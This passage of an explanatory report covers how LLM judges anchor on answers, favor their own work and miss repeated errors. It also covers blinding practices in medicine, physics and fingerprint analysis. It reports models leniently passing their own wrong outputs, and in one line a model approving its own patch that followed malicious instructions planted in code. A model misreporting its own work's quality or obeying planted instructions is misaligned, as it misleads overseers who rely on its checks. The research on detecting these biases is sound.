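| MirageCheck | 39.5% | 62.0% | 61.2% |

(The acceptance rates for right answers follow from the other two columns. Jin and colleagues state 71.0% for wrong answers accepted under direct judging, slightly below the average of their own detailed results.)

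Solving the problem again made judges accept more wrong answers. When the models saw only the image and the question, they repeated the original error, or gave an answer compatible with it, 79% of the time. Even a judge that rejected every answer different from its own could therefore have caught at most 21% of the errors, and the comparison step was apparently lenient enough to miss about half of those.

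The method worked for GPT-4 in 2023 because GPT-4 was grading much weaker models on problems it could often solve. When a model grades its own wrong answers, it is working on questions it has already got wrong at least once. Hiding the candidate answer removes the anchoring, but it doesn't help a judge that would make the same mistake without seeing the answer.

MirageCheck, Jin and colleagues' method, tries to find a smaller question the model can answer. Suppose the candidate says that a scan shows fluid around the left lung. The model answers the original question again without seeing the candidate and says the right lung. A prompt turns the disagreement into a neutral instruction to record which side the fluid is on. In a fresh conversation, the model sees only the image and that instruction, and its observation is then frozen. Another prompt compares the observation with the two answers,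 shown in random order, and MirageCheck keeps the candidate only if the observation supports it.

This nearly halved the share of wrong answers accepted, but the share of right answers accepted also fell, from 84% to 62%. If 70% of answers are right, as in the earlier calculations, the probability that an accepted answer is right is 0.79 with MirageCheck and 0.73 with direct judging. When the models revised their answers for five rounds based on these verdicts, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with direct judging and stayed at 41.3% with MirageCheck. MirageCheck therefore prevented the loss of accuracy but did not improve it much.

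None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. In the problem-solving experiments by Cheng and colleagues, seeing a wrong solution lowered GPT-5's score by only one point, so current models may anchor less on problems they can solve easily. That is little reassurance about problems at the edge of their ability, where people most need a judge.

### Locking the evidence before the score

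Judges can also anchor on labels attached to the candidates. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, kept the texts fixed and changed only what the judge was told about them. Five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries under five conditions:

- blind, with no labels
- "true" labels, which said that a language model had written one summary and older summarizing software the other
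- flipped labels, with the two swapped
- placebo labels, which were credible-looking badges that carried no information
- flipped labels followed, after the verdict, by the "true" ones.

In most trials, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the right verdict was a tie and even the "true" labels were arbitrary.

The proposed remedy is called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting a passage to support every note but giving no verdict. The notes are then locked, and the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only the notes. The summaries are ranked by total score.

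| Procedure | Ties declared when blind | Verdicts changed after the labels were corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | almost none | 76–85% |
| Same criteria, nothing locked | 71–84% | 76–82% |
| Evidence locked first | 82–94% | 5–22% |

Listing the criteria made judges much better at recognizing a tie but barely reduced the reversals, whereas locking the notes did reduce them. The criteria also did harm when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The share of verdicts favoring the padded summary rose by 9 to 14 points with criteria alone, 4 to 11 with a direct verdict, and at most 2 with locked notes.

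It's less clear that the reversals measure anchoring on labels. Judges giving direct verdicts hardly moved toward the flipped labels, so they had little label-induced error to correct. They may simply change their verdicts whenever they receive a correction, and none of the five conditions repeated the same labels to check how many verdicts would change anyway. The experiment also used small models, and Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

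This experiment tests exposure to labels, not to answers, because in every condition the judge reads both summaries before it writes anything. The labels are also visible at that stage. Locking stops a judge from rewriting its evidence to suit a verdict, but doesn't stop a label or an answer from influencing which evidence it selects. To guard against anchoring on an answer, the judge would have to lock something it wrote before reading the answer, like the description of good performance in the experiments by Andrade and colleagues.

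### Judging one's own work

Models that check their own work accept too much of it for three reasons, which researchers often treat as one. Suppose a model has written the shipping program with the faulty `>`.

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to favor text because it resembles what the model would write. For example, the model would score its own program above an equally good one in another style.

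*Same-conversation leniency* means a model judges work more favorably because it appears in the conversation as the model's own earlier turn. The model would rate the same work lower if a user pasted it into a new conversation.

A *repeated error* is a shared error in which the same model is both author and judge. For example, a model that always misreads "50 or more" as "more than 50" writes a program with that mistake, then judges the program correct wherever the program appears.

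Starting a fresh conversation removes same-conversation leniency, but the text and the model are unchanged, so there is no reason to expect it to remove self-preference or repeated errors.

The best evidence on leniency comes from *Self-Attribution Bias*, which compared ratings of the same code patches in different positions. When a user presented the patches in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working patch had a 0.99 chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen broken one. That chance fell to 0.92 when the model rated a patch from its own previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single turn. In another test, judging in the original conversation made a model five times more likely to approve a patch in which it had followed malicious instructions planted in the code.

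The drop mostly disappeared when the researchers replaced the judge's own patch with another model's. Developers who test a self-checking model on a stock set of examples can therefore miss the problem. Letting the model reason longer didn't consistently help.

Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference to its scores, typically less than half a point out of 10. Such labels did change scores in the experiment by Chae and colleagues, perhaps because story constraints give a judge less evidence than code does.

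*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a related blind spot, in which models fail to correct errors in their own output but can correct the same errors when they are presented from outside. The blind spot averaged 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. Since the models could correct these errors when something prompted them to, the blind spot doesn't come from making the same error again. The paper suggests that the training data contain few examples of a writer stopping to correct a mistake.

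A fresh conversation doesn't always produce a better review, though. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and compared reviews from the original session with reviews from a new one. It scored them by F1, which combines recall and precision.

| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
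| Separate reviewer that receives the context | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

A review in a new session clearly beat a second review in the same session. The first version of the paper also claimed an advantage over a single same-session review, but that result came from one of three runs, and the average difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) adds that the new session also hid the original request, so the conversation was not the only thing that changed.

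These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. Song planted the errors, so the reviewer hadn't made them, and *Self-Attribution Bias* found leniency mainly toward work the judge had actually produced. A reviewer that can't see the request also lacks the standard it should check the work against. For the shipping program, a new session helps only if it includes the sentence about orders of 50 or more.

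### Self-preference under explicit criteria

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether models still favor their own answers when they judge with a rubric of narrow yes-or-no criteria. Each of 12 models wrote answers and judged the answers from all 12. On two of the three benchmarks, a program can decide whether an answer meets each criterion. IFEval has instructions such as "no commas", and each LiveCodeBench criterion was that the code for a programming problem passes a particular test.

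For each judge, the researchers took the criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. Their measure of self-preference is

ratio = (wrong passes on the judge's own answers) / (average wrong passes on unrelated models' answers),

with both parts expressed as rates. A judge that is equally lenient to everybody scores 1. These are the results for GPT-5 and the largest other model from each developer:

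| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |

On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. On IFEval, nearly all had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5's ratio on IFEval could plausibly be anywhere between 0.5 and 2.5.

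A judge can have a ratio of 20 and still make very few mistakes. For example, it might wrongly pass 1 in 1,000 of other models' failures and 20 in 1,000 of its own. GPT-5, which had this ratio, was also the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts right.

Many of HealthBench's medical criteria are matters of opinion that no program can check, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges as the standard. Some judges favored their own answers, and others graded their own answers more harshly than those of unrelated models. GPT-5 overestimated its own overall score by about 4 points, and the largest distortion for any model was about 10 points, which could change the order of leading models. The bias affected criteria that penalize a fault more than those that reward a merit, and criteria about communication more than those about accuracy.

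Self-preference was much worse when judges chose between two answers than when they applied a rubric. A majority vote of judges from five developers reduced it but didn't eliminate it. More reasoning effort didn't reduce it on IFEval.

Pombal and colleagues call all of this self-preference, but their ratio can't distinguish self-preference from a model repeating its own mistake. If a model writes code that mishandles an empty list because it misunderstands how the language treats one, it will probably also predict that the code passes the empty-list test, even if it doesn't recognize the code or favor it.

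Jin and colleagues have the same difficulty. They had every model judge wrong answers from all six models, in a fresh conversation with the author's name hidden. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each author's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it. A judge that accepted half of other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own. A fresh conversation and hidden authorship therefore don't eliminate the effect. Much of it probably comes from judges repeating their original mistakes, since an answer to these questions can be as short as the name of an organ and so has little style to recognize.

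An experiment could test whether a judge is repeating an error or favoring its own text, using questions on which the judge and another model gave the same wrong answer in different words. The judge is repeating the error if it accepts both versions equally often, and favoring its own text if it accepts its own wording more often.

### When a second look pays off

Repeated errors limit what self-checking can achieve, but don't make it useless. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check the steps of their own solutions to very hard math problems, and compared the verdicts with those of human annotators. The share of steps the models judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right when solving. The two shares would be equal for a model that approved every step, so the models must have caught more real errors than they wrongly flagged correct steps, though this is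 a low bar for a checker.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the benefit on a larger scale, with 37 models and nine sets of problems in areas such as logic, mathematics and general knowledge. They imagined a system in which one model keeps producing answers until another accepts one. If it can continue indefinitely, the accepted answers are right as often as the verifier's acceptances are, so

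verifier gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right).

For the check in the first Bayesian example, the gain is 0.88 − 0.70 = 0.18. In trials with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per problem, the formula predicted the improvement well.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking answers by other models in the same family, and most from checking answers by models in other families. The gain was also smaller when the two models' answers were more alike. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

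Bias may not be the only reason strong models gain so little from checking their own solutions. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A model that checks its work while solving has already removed the errors it can detect, and it would miss most of the remaining ones again. A verifier from another family is more likely to catch them, although different models share some errors too.

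## Preregistration and blinding in science, medicine and forensics

Researchers in medicine, physics and forensic science guarded against fitted checks long before language models wrote tests. They developed four practices that each hide information from someone until a set time.

| Practice | What it hides | From whom | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | The data | Researchers choosing their hypotheses and analysis | They have filed a public plan |
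| Blinded outcome assessment | Which treatment each patient received | Whoever scores the patients' outcomes | The scores are final |
| Blind analysis | The result, or the data that would reveal it | Physicists choosing how to analyze an experiment | They have settled the method |
| Linear sequential unmasking | The suspect's sample | A forensic examiner studying a trace from a crime scene | The examiner has recorded the trace's features |

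A researcher who preregisters is like a tester who writes down expected values before opening the program. Blinded assessors and analysts can see everything except the information that would reveal which conclusion their choices favor.

### Plans filed before the data

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, define preregistration as documenting research decisions in a public, third-party repository before the data can influence them. In a drug trial, at the usual threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit on any one outcome. If researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes and report whichever looks best, the chance of at least one apparent benefit is about 40%. Naming the main outcome in advance brings that chance back to 2.5%.

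Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry, before publication, while none of the earlier ones were.

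Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their researchers had been free to call that measure the main outcome, 12 to 14 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, depending on whether the two successful trials were among the 12. That range is close to the earlier rate.

But registration and date coincide perfectly in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin found that newer trials weren't comparing drugs with tougher alternatives, since 64% used a placebo, against 60% earlier. Selective publication is unlikely, because nearly all trials of this size are published. They couldn't rule out improvements in ordinary heart care, which would leave less for a new drug to add, or the institute's closer involvement in running the later trials. They say their data can't show that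 registration caused the change.

The later trials also measured different outcomes. By a rough sorting of the published list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured outcomes such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which a drug can often change without preventing any deaths. Only 4 of the 25 later trials did. This doesn't account for the whole drop, because among trials that counted deaths or illness, the number finding a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

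Eighteen of the 25 trials had started before 2000, so they presumably registered partway through. Registering before publication still prevents researchers from switching outcomes at the last minute, but it's a weaker safeguard than registering before the first patient enrolls.

Psychologists have gone further with registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before the editors, reviewers or researchers know the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports with the first in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

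A rate of 96% is hard to believe, but the gap doesn't measure the effect of the format alone, because researchers chose which format to use. Those with risky ideas have more reason to choose a journal that will publish the study even if the idea fails. Scheel and colleagues call a reduction in publication bias or in false positives a plausible factor, and the comparison doesn't support a much stronger claim.

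Preregistration without the journal's advance commitment looks less effective. *Preregistration in practice* compared psychology studies that had earned a preregistration badge or prize with similar studies that weren't preregistered. Its authors expected fewer positive results and smaller effects in the preregistered studies, and found neither. But the preregistered studies had larger samples, which help researchers detect real effects, so a rise in true positives could have offset a fall in false ones.

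Economists have better evidence on what a plan has to contain. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one crosses the threshold for significance. Preregistration alone made no meaningful difference. They found significantly less p-hacking only in preregistered studies that also had a complete pre-analysis plan, which sets out in detail how the researchers will handle the data.

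A vague plan rules out very little. "We will test whether the drug improves heart health" allows any of the 20 outcomes, and researchers who file it can truthfully say they preregistered. Brodeur and colleagues found that many registrations had no analysis plan, or one too loose to constrain what the researchers did later. Authors who choose to write a complete plan may also be more careful in general, so comparing studies with and without complete plans doesn't isolate the effect of the plan.

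Researchers also depart from their plans. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. About 52% of the studies omitted a registered hypothesis, 57% added an unregistered one, and 18% changed the direction of a prediction. Claesen and colleagues accept that following a plan isn't always feasible or even desirable. If a measuring device turns out to have been broken, for instance, it would be silly to analyze its readings just because that was the plan. But if an article doesn't mention a change, only readers who look up the plan will know about it.

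### Scoring patients without knowing their treatment

In a medical trial, somebody has to decide whether each patient got better. When that takes judgment, as it does for a half-healed wound but not for a death, an assessor who hopes the treatment works may give treated patients the benefit of the doubt. Blinded outcome assessment prevents this by hiding from the assessor which treatment each patient received.

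Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, measured the bias using trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome, mostly in the same patients. Comparing trials that blind their assessors with trials that don't is a poor way to measure it, because the two groups differ in other respects. The study obtained usable data from 21 trials, with 4,391 patients. Most of the trials concerned surgery or other procedures, and most outcomes were subjective.

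They compared the two kinds of assessor by odds ratio. The odds of failure are the number of patients who failed to improve divided by the number who improved, and the odds ratio is the treated group's odds divided by the control group's. An odds ratio below 1 favors the treatment. On average, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors, an exaggeration of 36%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.43 to 0.96, so the true average exaggeration could be large or quite small. In the 12 trials whose data allowed a more exact paired calculation, the ratio was 0.76 instead of 0.64.

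Judging only a few patients differently can produce a bias this large. Suppose a trial treats 40 wounds and leaves another 40 as controls. A blinded assessor records 12 treated wounds and 15 control wounds as unhealed, so the odds ratio is (12/28)/(15/25), or 0.71. An assessor who knows which wounds were treated records three of those 12 as healed because they are borderline, but agrees about the rest. The odds ratio becomes (9/31)/(15/25), or 0.48. The assessors agree on 77 of 80 wounds, but the second assessor's odds ratio is about a third lower, which exaggerates the treatment's benefit.

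Hróbjartsson and colleagues calculate that, in the real trials, reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the difference between blinded and unblinded assessments. A high rate of agreement between two graders is therefore weak evidence that neither is biased, because even a few disagreements can bias the result if they lean one way. Unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded ones among control patients and 35% fewer among treated patients. They were more lenient toward both groups, but their extra leniency toward treated patients biased the result.

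The reviewers also used blinding in their own work. Knowing how a trial's two assessments had come out could bias judgments about whether the trial had other flaws, so the people who made those judgments worked from copies of the articles with the relevant results blanked out.

Each of the 21 trials had at least one possible complication. In some, for example, one assessor might have examined patients in person while the other looked at photographs. The effect also varied widely between trials, and in 6 of them the unblinded assessors were no more favorable to the treatment than the blinded ones. Still, later reviews also found exaggerated effects for subjective outcomes. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that, in Hróbjartsson's 2013 follow-up review, unblinded assessors exaggerated effects by 0.23 standard deviations on measurement scales. *Blinded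 Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* reports that earlier reviews found exaggeration of 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome.

The effect disappears when researchers pool objective and subjective outcomes and compare different trials, with a ratio of 1.01 in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*. A more recent synthesis, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, rates the certainty of between-trial evidence as low and that of within-trial evidence as moderate. The within-trial evidence deserves more weight, but it comes almost entirely from outcomes that involve judgment.

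A blinded assessor examines the wound without knowing which treatment the patient received, much as a judge might read a program without knowing who wrote it. The medical trials are therefore strong evidence for hiding authorship, but only indirect evidence for hiding answers from people who write checks.

### Settling the method before seeing the result

Unlike a wound assessment, a physicist's final result is a number that isn't open to interpretation. But physicists make hundreds of choices to reach that number, and each choice affects it.

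Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, describe experimenters who get a surprising result and search for mistakes. They usually find some, and correcting them moves the result. Once it agrees with the accepted value, they stop searching. Every correction may be sound, but they have only looked for mistakes while the answer was unwelcome. Four measurements of the speed of light made between 1930 and 1940 agreed with each other but were all about 17 km/s too low, and a later review named this habit as a suspected cause.

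To see whether it was common, Klein and Roodman took the histories of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron, and asked whether each new measurement fell closer to the average published at the time or to the value accepted in 2004. They used χ², which adds up squared distances in units of the stated uncertainty and should be about 83 for this many measurements if the uncertainties are right. It was 131 around the old averages and 250 around the modern values, so results did cluster near what people already believed. But they had picked the four histories themselves, and experiments that share a technique can also share its errors, so they treat this as circumstantial evidence.

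Tuning can also create a discovery from nothing. In an example of theirs, physicists start with 2,500 events and apply ten selection rules, each of which should keep 90% of the background. About 872 events should remain. If the physicists adjust every rule while watching the result, and each ends up keeping 1% more than it should, about 963 remain. Chance alone would vary the count by about 30, so the surplus of 91 is three standard deviations and looks like the beginnings of a new particle. (A 1% bias in all ten rules would take some work, as they admit.)

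A hidden offset prevents people from steering toward a known value. Suppose a team is measuring a small quantity that theory puts at 2.0. A computer secretly draws a random number, 31, and adds it to every result that the team sees. In a stricter version, the computer may also secretly reverse the sign before adding the number. The team gets a first result, corrects for the temperature of the detector, and then corrects its calibration:

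| Stage | True result | Displayed with offset | Displayed with sign reversed and offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analysis | 5.0 | 36.0 | 26.0 |
| After the temperature correction | 3.8 | 34.8 | 27.2 |
| After the calibration correction | 4.2 | 35.2 | 26.8 |

The team can see how far each correction moves the result and check that the size is reasonable, but it can't see whether the result is getting closer to 2.0. In an open analysis, the temperature correction would look encouraging, the calibration correction would look like a step backward, and somebody would probably ask to redo the calibration. In the blinded analysis, the team decides that both corrections are sound, declares the analysis finished, removes the offset and finds 4.2.

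The reversed sign matters when people want a large result rather than a particular value. With only an offset, they could still favor corrections that raise the number. The random offset also has to be large compared with the quantity itself, or people could tell from a negative number on the screen that the sign was reversed.

The KTeV experiment, which measured a slight difference in how nature treats matter and antimatter, hid from its physicists both the value of the result and the sign of any change in it. Two earlier experiments had disagreed, so any answer was going to please one camp. According to Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, the physicists learned the true value only a week before announcing it. They had to reveal the sign earlier, because they couldn't fully work out their uncertainties without knowing which way the result moved.

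Experimenters can even build the offset into the apparatus. In the early 1930s, Frank Dunnington's measurement of a property of the electron depended on an angle in his equipment. He asked his machinist to make the angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and measured it only when he was ready to publish. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) describes a modern version at a Japanese accelerator, where a program shifts the experiment's microwave frequency by a secret amount. The person who writes the program and the person who holds the password may not take part in the analysis. In a trial run with data from 2022, the team finished its analysis and then revealed the shift, −1,926 Hz, in May 2023.

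Hiding the final number isn't enough if a graph reveals the result. Physicists on BABAR, an experiment on short-lived particles called B mesons, were looking for a difference between two curves that any plot of them would have shown. They first disguised the plots by flipping one curve and shifting both. Later they found that they could do all the checks they needed on a plot of the two groups of data combined.

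Physicists searching for rare events use a different method, called the hidden box. They know where real events would appear in their data, so they hide that region from themselves and choose their selection rules using the events around it. They look at the hidden region only once the rules are final. Physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory introduced the method around 1990, in an experiment that found no events in the hidden region.

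#### Objections to working blind

The most serious complaint is that people who aren't allowed to look may miss something obvious. Klein and Roodman repeat a physicist's story about searching for a rare decay of the pion. An earlier experiment had suggested that it happened less than once in a million decays, so the team concentrated on removing background. Then a rival laboratory reported it at about one in ten thousand, and the signal turned out to have been in the team's own data since the first day.

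Their answer is to hide as little as possible, or to let people explore part of the data freely. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) adds that any data used to design the analysis must stay out of the final result. This is much like writing a rubric from sample answers that nobody will grade.

Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts* reports that blind analyses are harder to design and take longer to finish, and that some scientists resent spending time on fake data. Klein and Roodman reply that in the cases they describe, the only delay came from people checking their work more carefully before the result was revealed. They count that as a benefit, which seems reasonable, although they chose the cases as examples of success.

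Physicists don't fully agree about what to do if a mistake turns up after the blinded result is revealed. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* says that the collaboration must accept the result without changing any step, or the analysis isn't fully blind. Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a number known to be wrong, and would fix the mistake and say so in the article. A group testing the law of gravity at Irvine in the 1980s published its blind result first and its improvements afterward, so readers could judge both.

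MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) want other sciences to adopt blind analysis but see two obstacles. Researchers have to find ways to disguise data while leaving enough intact to analyze, and they need a reason to adopt a method that makes pleasing results harder to get. In psychology, Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* proposes that a data manager disguise the data while another person designs the analysis. The analyst could then respond to surprises, such as a batch of impossible answers, that might not be covered by a plan written before the data were collected. This is an attractive compromise for anyone who can't write all their criteria in advance. MacCoun and Perlmutter also say that experiments are needed to test how well these methods work, and few have come from physics. No experiment described here compared a blind team with an unblinded team on the same data.

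### Describing the trace before seeing the suspect

Blind analysis suits procedures that a computer can run. Klein and Roodman doubt that any blind method works when people pick out signals by inspecting events one at a time. Fingerprint examiners work in much the same way, and they have had to control the order in which they see information instead.

A fingerprint examiner compares a latent print, an often smudged impression left at a crime scene, with an exemplar, a clear print from a known person. The evidence consists mainly of minutiae, the places where a ridge ends or splits. In a smudged print, a faint mark could be a minutia or just dirt. An examiner who can see the suspect's print may decide by looking at the same spot on it, and then count the mark as a point of agreement. That point is a fitted check, because the examiner would probably have interpreted the mark differently with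 a different suspect.

A rule called linear ACE (analysis, comparison and evaluation) requires examiners to finish and document their analysis of a latent print before looking at any known print. They may revise the analysis afterward but must record the revisions separately. Linear sequential unmasking extends the idea to other kinds of evidence and releases case information in stages.

*Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) measured how much examiners revise their markup. The study gave 170 practicing examiners 22 pairs of prints each. The software first showed the latent print alone, and the examiners marked its features and rated its quality. It then showed the exemplar and logged every change.

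Examiners added or deleted minutiae in 90.3% of the comparisons where they concluded that both prints came from the same finger. Every examiner revised at least some markings. Many of the identifications that rested on eight or fewer matching minutiae relied on some that the examiner had added during the comparison. When the exemplar did come from the same finger, examiners identified 26% of the latent prints they had first judged good enough only to rule people out.

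These revisions aren't necessarily mistakes. Examiners spend longer on a print once they have found a possible alignment, and a clear print of the right finger can help them notice real details in a smudged one. Even when they didn't declare a match, examiners added features more often if the prints came from the same finger, although they weren't told which pairs did. Although 90% of identifications involved changes, only one identification in the whole study was false, so a change alone is weak evidence of an error.

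The one error looks like a result of the mechanism that the rule is meant to expose. The changes were extreme, and the examiner had added almost all of the matching minutiae after seeing the exemplar. A single case can't show how often this happens, but anyone reading the log could have seen how little agreement there was at first.

#### The Mayfield case

In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, and Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. The FBI attributed the print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Spanish police then traced it to another man, Ouhnane Daoud. According to the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, Mayfield spent 14 days in custody before the FBI withdrew its identification and apologized.

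The investigators had prints from the true source, Daoud, which is rare in such cases. The DOJ's *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes* compares the 15 points that the first examiner had charted as matching Mayfield with the same places on Daoud's finger. Five of the 15 had no counterpart in Daoud's print, and the latent print on its own gave little or no reason to mark them. Before seeing Mayfield's print, the examiner had recorded seven features of the latent print to search a database, and none of the five was among them. He appears to have found the five in Mayfield's print and then read them into the latent print.

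Ulery and colleagues note that he also changed his reading of five of the seven features he had originally recorded, to better fit Mayfield's print.

A second FBI examiner and a unit chief then confirmed the identification, both knowing the first examiner's conclusion. An outside expert appointed by the court also confirmed it. He seems to have known the FBI's conclusion too, and later described how his mind had shifted toward agreeing with it. The identification was wrong, and the agreement of these four experienced people did not amount to four independent checks.

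An international panel of examiners thought that failure to follow the proper steps was a primary cause of the mistake, along with the pressure of a famous case. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General agreed that the examiners could have avoided the error by applying accepted principles more rigorously, but it put more weight on bad luck. The other 10 of the 15 points really were similar on both men's fingers. The outside expert said he had never seen or read of two people's prints sharing even eight, a number many US laboratories are comfortable with. If the first examiner had documented everything in the right order and thrown out all five doubtful points, he would still have had ten similar points.

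The examiners also explained away visible differences between the prints. A verifier who didn't know the first conclusion could have helped most here, so the panel recommended blind verification.

#### What examiners say against the rule

Some forensic scientists prefer that the examiner move back and forth between analysis and comparison. A smudged print may not make sense on its own. Ulery and colleagues agree that looking back from the exemplar to the latent print is necessary to find discrepancies. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General also considers it normal to leave some questions, such as whether a ridge ends or splits, open until the comparison.

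The linear rule already allows for most of this. Examiners still see the exemplar, but later, and they may make changes as long as they record them. They can no longer present a feature they found late as though they had found it at the start.

A more practical worry is the time it takes to mark up every print in detail before a comparison and to bring in a verifier who knows nothing about the case. American laboratories differed widely in how much they required examiners to write down, and in 2014 there were no enforced standards. Laboratories could save the full procedure for poor prints and for identifications that rest on few minutiae, where late additions can decide the outcome. That would take less time, but examiners would have to recognize that a case is hard before they have been persuaded otherwise.

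### Mistakes that survive all four

A check fixed in advance can still be a poor guide to whether patients are better off. In SANDS, one of the two successful heart trials in Kaplan and Irvin's later group, the researchers measured the thickness of an artery wall, as they had declared they would. The treatment improved this measure but made no difference to deaths or cardiovascular events, and treated patients had significantly more adverse events.

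Blinded assessors can all use the same bad scale, and they can sometimes guess which treatment a patient received. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials where assessors could clearly tell, for example when X-rays showed ceramic material that only one treatment used.

Klein and Roodman stress that blind analysis in physics addresses only the experimenter's bias. It doesn't correct a miscalibrated detector, for example. For other errors, they suggest having separate groups analyze the same data, each with its own hidden offset, so that the groups can't drift toward each other's results. The groups switch to a common offset when they are ready to compare. This can expose a mistake in one group's analysis, but a faulty detector would still give every group the same bad data.

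The Mayfield case points to a problem with choosing suspects by computer search. A computer picked out his print by searching a database of more than 47 million people for the closest matches. Suppose a stranger's print had a one in ten million chance of resembling the latent print as closely as his did. That would be powerful evidence against a suspect whom detectives had found by other means. But in a search of 47 million people, about five innocent people would match that closely, even counting only one finger each. A member of the international panel told the investigators that he had come across 25 to 30 false identifications in 14 years of reviewing them for the profession's certification board, and that all but one had started with a computer search. Even if an examiner records every feature of the latent print before seeing the suspect's, the computer has still selected the suspect's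 print for its resemblance.

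## How to keep check writers from seeing the answer

A project can keep check writers from seeing the candidate answer by controlling what each person or model may read, and when. The arrangement described here combines steps that software teams, benchmark builders and scientists have used separately. None of the studies in this section compared the full arrangement with a simpler one.

Suppose the shop wants its shipping program written again, this time by one AI agent, with another agent writing the checks.

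### From a frozen description to a logged result

The team first freezes the task description and the interface, which specifies how other code calls the program and what it gets back. Under the description, orders of 50 or more ship free, smaller orders cost 5 to ship, and the program rejects negative totals. Under the interface, `shipping_fee(total)` returns the fee or, if it rejects the total, raises a `ValueError`, a standard Python error. A test can then require that error without requiring a particular message. Many of SWE-bench's over-strict tests required a name or wording that the task description never mentioned, and a stated interface would have prevented some of them.

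In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 61 programming tasks this way. Each task has a frozen "contract" that lists, for every requirement, the expected and forbidden outcomes, the earlier behavior that must not change, and what the programmer is free to choose. An independent reviewer checks the contract before anyone writes tests from it.

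An agent in a fresh context then writes the checks from the frozen documents. *Veritas* (2026) calls this working "closed book" in its prompt for models that write checks, which means they must infer the right result from the task and never from a solution. The prompt also forbids them to demand an exact match where the task doesn't require one. For the shop, the agent writes six tests, for orders of 80, 50, 49.99, 20, 0 and −1. The test for 0 is wrong because it expects the program to refuse the order, but according to the description the program should refuse only negative totals.

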